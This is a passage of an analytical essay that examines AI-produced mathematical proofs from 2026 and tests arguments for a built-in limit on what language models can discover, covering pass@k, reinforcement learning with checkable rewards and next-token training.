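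Gowers first points out that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this means that there is a number N such that every odd number larger than N is the sum of three primes. But nobody would say that Vinogradov found an example of N, because all the difficulty lies in proving that the three primes exist. Mathematicians also search for examples within ordinary proofs, such as an intermediate statement that is both true and useful.

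His preferred explanation is that language models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can try many approaches that a person would consider unpromising. People have to be choosier, and good mathematicians develop what Gowers calls a "nose" for when they are making progress. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps, with ten options at each. There are a trillion possible routes, but a mathematician who can rule out all but two options at each step has only 4,096 to try.

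Gowers suspected that models did not yet have this ability. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often responded that it hadn't solved his problem but had reduced it to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

The numbers since then don't support the idea that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples. For the 300 open problems that papers mention most, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) reports that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Gowers was right about the famous cases known in August, but there were few of them, and later results included proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and many other positive statements.

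His explanation in terms of search still holds, since a model can also find a proof by trying a thousand known methods. Gowers suggested that a sign of models going beyond this would be proofs whose methods are surprising and hard to find by accident, but look beautiful and natural in hindsight. His standard was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a many-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three form a line. The new method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found further uses for it.

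### Inside three proofs

Rajagopal's account of ChatGPT's result on sums, which Gowers includes in his post, lets readers separate the old ingredients from the new one. The problem concerns the sums that you can make by adding, say, four numbers from a set of whole numbers, with repeats allowed. The number of different sums depends on how often two choices give the same total. Nathanson, who posed the problem, wanted to know how large the numbers in the set must be to achieve every possible number of different sums.

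Rajagopal had controlled these coincidences with powers. In the set 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, each number produces one coincidence with the next:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0

4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0

This works, but the numbers grow exponentially. A set of 21 of them already reaches 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion. ChatGPT instead started with numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on whose short sums never coincide, then added 0 and four times each number. Every u then gives exactly one coincidence of the required kind:

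u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0

A set of the same size has about half as many coincidences as before, which is enough. The numbers can be far smaller, because mathematicians have known since 1938 how to build coincidence-free sets whose largest member grows only as a power of the set's size. The improvement matters only for enormous sets. Rajagopal calculated that the guaranteed bound for sums of four numbers grows as the 640th power of the set's size, which eventually falls below any exponential.

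The coincidence-free sets were already known, and the rest of the proof closely followed Rajagopal's own. The new step was to pair each u with its multiple. Rajagopal calls this "completely original", as far as he can tell, and says he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. But he had asked the model, through Gowers, whether small numbers could behave like the powers he had used. So a person had identified the question that the new idea answers, even though Gowers supplied no mathematics.

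The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when you place n points on a flat surface. A large square grid with spacing 1 gives nearly 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points. Paul Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is one fifth, points five steps apart along a row or column are one unit apart, and so are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 neighbours one unit away, which gives nearly 6n pairs.

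Erdős increased the count by choosing distances that are sums of two squares in more and more ways. The total then grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly faster. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so for any ε above zero, the count would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that for some fixed ε above zero, the count can reach n^(1+ε) for arbitrarily large n.

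The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. His attempt weakens the argument in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, that an expert in that field would probably have found a counterexample by looking for one but had no reason to look. The model combined two known fields, but the way it did so taught specialists something they could use. Within a week of the announcement, people had adapted the core of the proof to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

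The third proof established a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude later proved in full. The hypothesis places all the zeros of the zeta function in the vertical strip between 0 and 1 on the line at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edge that gets thinner further up. In October, OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8, and by symmetry none to the left of 1/8. It follows that the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis gives about 10¹².

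The 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes by filtering out others. It presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who saw little originality in it, and the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both can be right, because the first reader was judging the methods and Calegari was judging the result.

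### Proofs that are harder to place

Roman Sauer, who works on geometry and groups, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended. The trick and both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

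Sauer's praise is compatible with the claim that models recombine existing ideas. He invented the trick, and the achievement was recognizing that it would work on two problems where he hadn't applied it. That is very close to what Patel asked for when he wondered why models never connected the facts they had learned.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may go further. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that many optimisation problems remain extremely hard even for someone who will accept an answer only slightly better than today's main technique gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), her husband Scott Aaronson reproduces the messages she sent after a first look at the paper. She found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists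 had been using. (A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors.)

Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI. She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code. On her first reading, the proof met only one of the two conditions in Gowers's test, because it was surprising but didn't look natural. It could come to look more natural, since mathematicians often need years to find the simple idea inside a complicated argument.

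| Result | Known before | What the model added | Beyond being new to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of whole numbers (reported in May) | Rajagopal's construction and coincidence-free sets | Pairs of u and 4u in place of powers | Recombination with an original step |
| Unit distance (May) | Erdős's grids and algebraic number theory | A way to use the second to beat the first | Recombination |
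| Zero-free strip (October) | Two methods of comparison | A new sieve and a way to combine the methods | Recombination with a new tool |
| Unique Games (October) | Other codes for the same kind of proof | A new recursive code | New object in an existing framework |

So far, none of the four is a new framework. In Boden's terms, the first three are mostly combinational and the fourth is exploratory.

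The Riemann proof can't go in the table yet because mathematicians don't know which ideas made it possible, even though they know that the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also took more than a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a decisive suggestion late in the argument. The year's most famous result is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than many of the October proofs that are little known outside mathematics.

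### A check from cryptography

Cryptographers spend years trying to break each other's designs, which makes their field a useful comparison. In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). For a 128-bit key, that would cut an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

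On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers in which an internal Claude model studied lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions on which much quantum-resistant encryption is based. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that Lean has checked the proofs. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, though they expect the attack to improve.

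HAWK is the more informative case for this dispute. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had suggested to Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty keeps people away, so models find easy solutions that nobody looked for. Neglect can hardly explain the attack on HAWK, because experts had reviewed the scheme for two years to find attacks. Still, many conjectures have been open for much longer than two years, and an attack can succeed without a new kind of idea.

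### What the critics said before October and what they say now

In 2026, models many times met Wyeth's standard of proving a genuine open conjecture. Critics that summer accepted this and made narrower claims. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted the year's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It called them relatively low-hanging fruit and noted that none had required an extensive new theory.

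The first two of those claims now look wrong. Counterexamples were a minority of the results, and the Riemann hypothesis is hardly an easy problem. Researchers had not generally neglected the October problems either. Aaronson mentions a community that was trying to prove L = BPL, roughly the claim that computers with very little memory gain nothing from random choices, and OpenAI's model proved it. Gowers had also reasoned in August that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced far more results. That increase came within two months, though most of OpenAI's attempts still failed.

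The objection about theory remains. According to the essay on Schneier's site, much of mathematics advances by identifying the right objects and building a theory around them, and models are weak at this. The work of Évariste Galois is probably the best example. He wanted to know which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and taking roots. He studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions and found that these rearrangements had a structure of their own. Mathematicians now call such structures groups and use them for questions that have nothing to do with solving equations.

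No result from 2026 clearly refutes that, but the October release was a poor test of it. OpenAI gave its model stated problems and counted the solutions, so a model that spent three hours developing a promising theory and proved nothing would have counted as a failure. Hardly anyone had understood the proofs, either, when the first verdicts were published. The code in the Unique Games proof might be useful beyond that proof, or it might be a clumsy device that nobody needs again.

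Since October, the argument has moved from solving problems to choosing them. Nicholas Williams wrote in *100+ reactions* that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, asks mathematicians to decide what they want from their field instead of waiting to see what AI does to it. Sauer distrusts this defence of mathematicians' role and warns that their role will shrink if they retreat to whatever still seems human.

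Daniel Litt's position has changed less than the headlines might suggest. In August, Litt (2026) imagined in *The End of Mathematics* how mathematical progress could stall even if AI became better than people at every part of the subject, a future he wanted to avoid but did not predict. In September, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) described AI systems as "autonomously resolving major open questions", expected the trend to continue for another year and called for a radical rethinking of the profession. His concern is whether people will continue to understand mathematics, regardless of whether models can do it.

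Working mathematicians also report that proving things is only part of the job. In late October, the blogger dynomight estimated that AI had raised their own productivity at mathematics by about 50%, compared with Pixton's 15%. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) describes steps that include thinking of theorems, proving them and reorganising the result, and rates AI as good at some steps but still pretty bad at others.

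The clearest evidence of a new framework would be mathematicians using a model's concepts to ask their own questions. Citing a theorem isn't enough, because a theorem can be useful even if nobody cares how it was proved. For example, four other papers in the October release cite the zero-free strip, but they rely on the result and come from the same model. The follow-up to the unit distance proof comes closer because people applied the proof's method elsewhere, but they used it to settle an existing conjecture rather than to ask new questions.

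## Testing the arguments for a built-in limit

No language model has clearly produced a new framework, but that alone is weak evidence that none can. People who believe in a built-in limit therefore usually base their arguments on how the models work. Four such arguments are common, and each leads to a prediction that researchers can at least partly check.

### Whether a text predictor can only reshuffle its text

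A language model learns to predict its training text and writes by choosing likely tokens. Critics conclude that whatever it writes must already be in that text or be a rearrangement of it. If they are right, no model should produce an important true result that nobody had written down.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) state the claim formally in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They place a task beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or information from after training ended. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. On a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

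To test this, they measured a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They also asked an LLM to write a script that would invent such measurements, first from the circuit's basic figures and then from the full experimental procedure. The invented data were easy to recognise. Real readings of voltage and current contain separate errors, so the real data deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, while the invented data matched it to within about 10⁻¹⁶ ohms. Even with the full procedure, the script kept every voltage below 0.3 volts and so missed the range where the diodes have an effect.

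This is a good reason not to let an LLM make up measurements, but it has little bearing on discovery. A physicist who made up readings might be caught in the same way, which is one reason physicists run experiments. An agent connected to the circuit could read the sensor. The condition about recent information has a similar weakness, because a model can read about new events in its context.

The convex hull is a poor boundary too, because what falls inside it depends on how you turn text into points. Suppose you represent each sentence as a list of zeros and ones that records which word is in each position. Every sentence is then a corner of a many-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. Every new sentence would therefore lie outside the hull, yet models routinely write sensible new sentences.

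A network can learn a rule from examples and apply it to new cases, so training a model on certain examples does not by itself limit it to them. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so trillions of training tokens can contain only a tiny share of their sums. A model that reliably adds such numbers must have learned something more general than the sums it saw. GPT-5's long running totals are another example of applying a rule to new cases, because researchers made up the pairs of words and numbers for that test.

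A weaker version of the argument is that models can produce new sentences and new sums, but only by rearranging existing ideas. This is harder to refute, but it also rules out much less. Every Lean proof is an arrangement of permitted steps, so a system that could only rearrange could still prove any theorem whose proof Lean can check. This version implies a limit only if models also can't find the few valuable arrangements among the many worthless ones. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that they can in mathematics.

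The blogger Sean Goedecke replies in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that people also make new ideas out of what they have read and experienced. If rearranging existing material couldn't produce new ideas, people couldn't have them either, unless inspiration is supernatural. I think this defeats the general argument, though it doesn't show that models rearrange material as well as people do.

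Goedecke also considered whether models lacked ideas because they couldn't run experiments. He thought mathematics was the strongest counterexample, because it needs no laboratory and models had not yet produced interesting results there. Models have since produced such results, so the explanation looks more plausible than it did when he wrote.

He was unimpressed by systems that combine a model with a program that checks its output, and compared them to a random number generator with a test for primes. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how rare the target is. About one in every 230 numbers with a hundred digits is prime, so random guessing soon finds one. Random guessing would almost never find a long proof, so a model that finds one in a few hours must be choosing far better than chance.

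### Whether models fail outside their training distribution

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the scientist and author Gary Marcus makes a more careful argument. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks can generalise to new cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on cases that don't. His evidence includes Apple's puzzle study, in which Claude solved fewer than 80% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight. One of the study's lead authors told him that giving the models the solution method hadn't helped.

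Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs. But he argues that they often fail for lack of memory, which wouldn't explain the failure of a machine with gigabytes of memory.

Marcus's prediction is hard to check because it isn't clear what counts as "outside" the training distribution. He calls the failures on the Tower of Hanoi embarrassing partly because programs that solve the puzzle are freely available on the web. By that standard, the puzzle is well inside the distribution, so the failures aren't examples of the problem he describes. He could reasonably reply that a written list of 255 moves is outside the distribution even though the programs are inside it, but he would need to say so before seeing the result.

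In comments under his essay, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the eight-disc puzzle. Another had got a solution for nine discs and wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted its model to make that work. These are only anecdotes, but if every success is taken to mean that the task was within the limit after all, no result can count against the claim.

There are several ways to fix the boundary in advance, and each tests something different:

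- **By date.** A problem is outside if nobody had published its solution when training ended. This rules out a remembered answer but not a familiar method. By this standard, the open conjectures that models settled in 2026 were outside, and the claim is false.
- **By controlled training.** Researchers train a small model themselves, for example on sums of up to five digits, and test it on ten. This makes "outside" exact, but the result may not apply to much larger models.
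- **By a new rule.** A critic invents a task, publishes it with a predicted score, and only then lets anyone run the model.

The last is the most practical for the strongest models, but it needs a comparison with a familiar task of similar length. An ordinary Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes at least 255 moves. If discs may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving five discs from one end peg to the other takes at least 242 (3⁵ − 1). A model that solved the first puzzle but not the second would probably have trouble with the changed rule rather than the length. This variant is also well known, so a real test would need a less familiar one.

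Suppose the critic predicts at least 80% success on the familiar puzzle and at most 20% on the altered one. Scores of 85% and 10% would support the prediction, while 85% and 75% would refute it. Scores of 15% and 10% would show only that both puzzles were too hard.

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to this design because its games have unfamiliar rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on it fits Marcus's claim. But the benchmark has no equally long games with familiar rules for comparison, so the score could also reflect the models' trouble with spatial problems.

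Critics should also specify whether a developer may train the model on the new kind of task. If a few weeks of practice bring the task inside the training distribution, the developer can overcome the boundary. It would be a more serious limit in research, where people often can't know in advance what the model should practise. How much such practice can add to a model's abilities is disputed.

### Whether checkable rewards only sharpen existing abilities

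In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts, which might let it go beyond its training text. According to the sharpening argument, this training adds less than it seems to, because it can reward a correct solution only if the model already produces it sometimes. Making that solution more likely also makes others less likely. If so, a trained model should become more reliable on problems that its base model (the same model before this training) could already solve in enough attempts, but it should not solve new ones.

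Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.02. The trained model solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. Averaged over both problems, the scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
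|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The trained model is more than 20 times as likely to answer correctly on a single attempt. With 35 or more attempts, the base model does better because it can eventually solve both problems. That advantage is useful only to someone who can make many attempts and recognise a correct answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised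 the share of practice problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, as the sharpening argument predicts, but they checked this on only two problems.

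The way training assigns credit helps explain the losses. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Updates from other problems still change the same weights.

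Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves (RLVR is a common abbreviation for this kind of training). The model may lose its rare correct solutions before training samples them often enough to reinforce them. In a study with 3,000 prompts, Zhou preserved such solutions by keeping the model close to its base version on the problems at risk. The shrinkage therefore seems to depend on the training recipe rather than follow necessarily from using rewards.

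### What the replies to the sharpening argument show

A falling average can hide new abilities. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of eight problems and no chance of solving another two. After training, it reliably solves five of the eight but can no longer solve the other three, and it can now solve one of the two it never could before. Its average pass@256 falls from about 80% to 60%.

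In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found gains and losses of this kind in a model with seven billion weights. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Much of the damage came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the practice problems, average pass@256 on two harder tests fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

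If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, that suggests a success rate of around 1/8, which already makes its pass@256 almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Because there were no successes to reward, those updates could only shift probability from the failed approaches to others.

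However, a model can fail all 256 attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore have existed before, but succeeded too rarely to show up in the test.

Another test is to run this kind of reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, as the 2025 project ProRL did. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that prolonged training helps in unfamiliar domains where the base model starts out weak. In mathematics and programming, where base models are already heavily trained, the gains on hard problems may be smaller than the losses on easy ones.

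They reproduced part of this in a small image experiment where they controlled all the training. They first trained a network on some classes of image far more than others, then rewarded it for correct labels. Reward training on the common classes reduced coverage, the share of images the network could label correctly at least once in many attempts. Reward training on the rare classes raised coverage at first, but coverage fell again as the network forgot the common classes. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ordinary reward training changes an LLM's internal representations very little, which supports the sharpening argument as a description of many current training runs.

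Cai and colleagues show that developers can extend the range of problems a model can solve by giving it a few worked solutions. They used 256 attempts per problem to find those just within or just beyond a model's reach, gave it worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reward training. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary reward training had lowered it by 0.5 points. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards alone would have been enough. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain new abilities by training on a stronger model's solutions.

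Even pure sharpening could matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would find the whole proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too many to run. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, the model finds the proof about 12% of the time. The base model gave the proof a probability above zero, but it does the same for nearly any text. Saying that the proof was "already in" the base model is therefore meaningful only with a stated limit on the number of attempts.

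The sharpening argument is also hard to reconcile with the reshuffling argument. If rewards only bring out abilities that models gained in pre-training, then learning to predict text was enough to make them capable of this year's proofs. Critics who use both arguments have to explain how the models produced those proofs.

These experiments used fairly small models; the largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights. They limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that better exploration, more training or longer interaction with an environment might change it. The hint-counting test on GLM 5.3 also suggests that further training can do much more, though that training may have included more than rewards.

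### Whether next-token learning is too short-sighted

The last of the four arguments concerns tasks that require a plan before the first word. Whoever invents the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" has to think of the punchline before writing the question. A model trained to predict one token at a time might learn to finish such jokes without learning to plan them.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, turned this idea into four small tasks:

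| Task | What the model must produce |
|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two items and the "parent" they share |
| Triangle discovery | Three items that are all linked to one another |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of links that would form a circle |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of links that would form a line |

The first two tasks resemble finding connections between known facts, and the other two resemble designing a puzzle. In each task, the model trains on examples and then must produce new ones. Its score is the share of its outputs that follow the rule, are not in the training data and don't repeat each other. If 500 of 1,000 outputs follow the rule, but 300 of those are copies of training examples and another 50 are repeats, the score is 15%.

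Sibling discovery shows how the short-sightedness could arise. The examples put the two siblings first and the parent last. When a model learns to predict the parent, both siblings are already in the context, so it only has to find what they have in common. Training therefore does little to teach it to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. Instead, it has to learn which siblings can follow each first sibling. With 100 parents and 50 children each, a planner needs to learn 5,000 parent-child links, while a model without a plan needs about 250,000 pairs of siblings.

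Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with training models to predict several tokens together. Predicting several tokens together raised the scores of a two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma on all four tasks, by nearly five times on the two discovery tasks. The scores rose mainly because the model copied fewer training examples. Small diffusion models, which fill in a whole sequence over several rounds, also scored up to five times as high as next-token models of similar size. Small models of the usual type gained much less from predicting several tokens together.

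In a second experiment, they placed a random, meaningless string before each training example, then gave the model new random strings at test time, a method they call seed-conditioning. The model produced varied and original outputs even when the software always picked the most probable token, so all the variety came from the strings. They suggest that the string lets a model settle on one idea before it begins to write, though they say they don't fully understand why the method works.

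The evidence for short-sightedness is good on these tasks, but it doesn't establish a built-in limit. Nagarajan and colleagues found that next-token models learned inefficiently, not that they couldn't learn. They expect the gap to shrink with more training data. If the problem persisted in large models, developers could change the training method, and the result would still be a language model.

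Their experiments also left out reasoning text and reinforcement learning, which today's models depend on. A model with reasoning text can write "sneakers" first and then compose the question. In the other three tasks, no item naturally comes first, so changing the order doesn't help in the same way. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out ideas one by one is an efficient way to search a large space. That concern is fair, but the long proofs of 2026 show that today's models can plan far ahead in at least one field, efficiently or not.

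These tasks are far from real research. The models had between 86 million and two billion weights, and the new examples followed the same pattern as the old ones. Nagarajan and colleagues did not study the kind of creativity that changes the rules. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) used even smaller models, with up to 100 million weights, and found a trade-off between an output's novelty and its usefulness. They suggest that this might explain why AI research ideas look new but prove hard to carry out. They describe their findings as only a starting point for understanding the largest models.

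Models often repeat themselves when asked for ideas, as the short-sightedness argument predicts. But the wording of the prompt, a narrow set of examples or training on people's preferences could also cause this. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train two large models with the same data and computing power, one to predict single tokens and the other to predict several together, and then compare their ideas.

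### Whether scaling is running out

In November 2026, the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its third report, which describes a different kind of limit. According to the main conclusions listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), scaling, or using ever more data and computing power, drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into constraints on both. The frontier is therefore shifting towards reasoning and towards using more computation while a model answers.

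In *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports that the study's panel wrote that new high-quality data are running short and that computing power for the strongest models costs too much. The panel found no sign of an economic effect from AI in national statistics or company returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".

None of this implies a limit on what a language model can think. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error rate by a fifth, from 20% to 16% and then to 12.8%. If budgets grow tenfold in two years, the error rate falls from 20% to 16%. If investors lose patience and budgets only double in that time, it falls to about 18.7%. Users would notice much slower progress, even though the relationship between computing power and errors hadn't changed.

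To distinguish a shortage of money from a limit in the method, researchers should plot performance against computing power as well as time. If progress slows over the years but stays on the same curve against computing power, money is the constraint. If extra computing power stops helping, the method may be near a limit, or the test may be too easy to show further gains. Methods also improve over time, so each comparison should hold the method fixed.

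A shortage of data falls between the two. In mathematics and programming, training with checkable rewards can make up for missing text, but feedback on open-ended work is harder to get. A shortage of good text could therefore slow progress on open-ended work more than on proofs, even if language models have no built-in limit that prevents them from doing it.

The AI100 panel doesn't expect progress to stop. Smith also reports that the panel concluded the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace continues. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) likewise describes AI's capabilities as advancing quickly.

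### How the arguments stand

| Argument | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A text predictor can only reshuffle its text | Refuted as stated, because models have proved important results that nobody had written down | Someone finds that the main proofs were already in print |
| Models fail outside their training distribution | Weakened. It is false if "outside" means unsolved, but still plausible for unfamiliar kinds of task | Models do as well on tasks with newly invented rules as on familiar ones of the same length, which would refute it. A large gap through several generations would strengthen it |
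| Checkable rewards only sharpen existing abilities | Weakened. It describes many training runs well, but not a fixed limit | The base versions of the strongest models solve the same hard problems in a realistic number of attempts, which would restore it |
| Next-token learning is too short-sighted | Still standing as a claim about inefficient learning in small models, but untested as a limit on large ones | The gap disappears in large models that use reasoning text, which would refute it. It would become stronger if predicting several tokens gave large models clearly better ideas |
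| Scaling is running out | Still standing as a claim about cost and data, but not evidence of a limit on thought | Performance stops improving with more computing power on tests that still have room for improvement |

The reshuffling argument fails, but critics could still be right that models don't build new theories. Those critics need to explain why, and saying that models only recombine existing ideas isn't enough, since Darwin also recombined existing ideas.

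The sharpening argument may be the easiest to settle, because a developer already has versions of the model from before and after reward training. The developer could run both on the same open problems, check every answer with a program, and publish how many attempts each needed.
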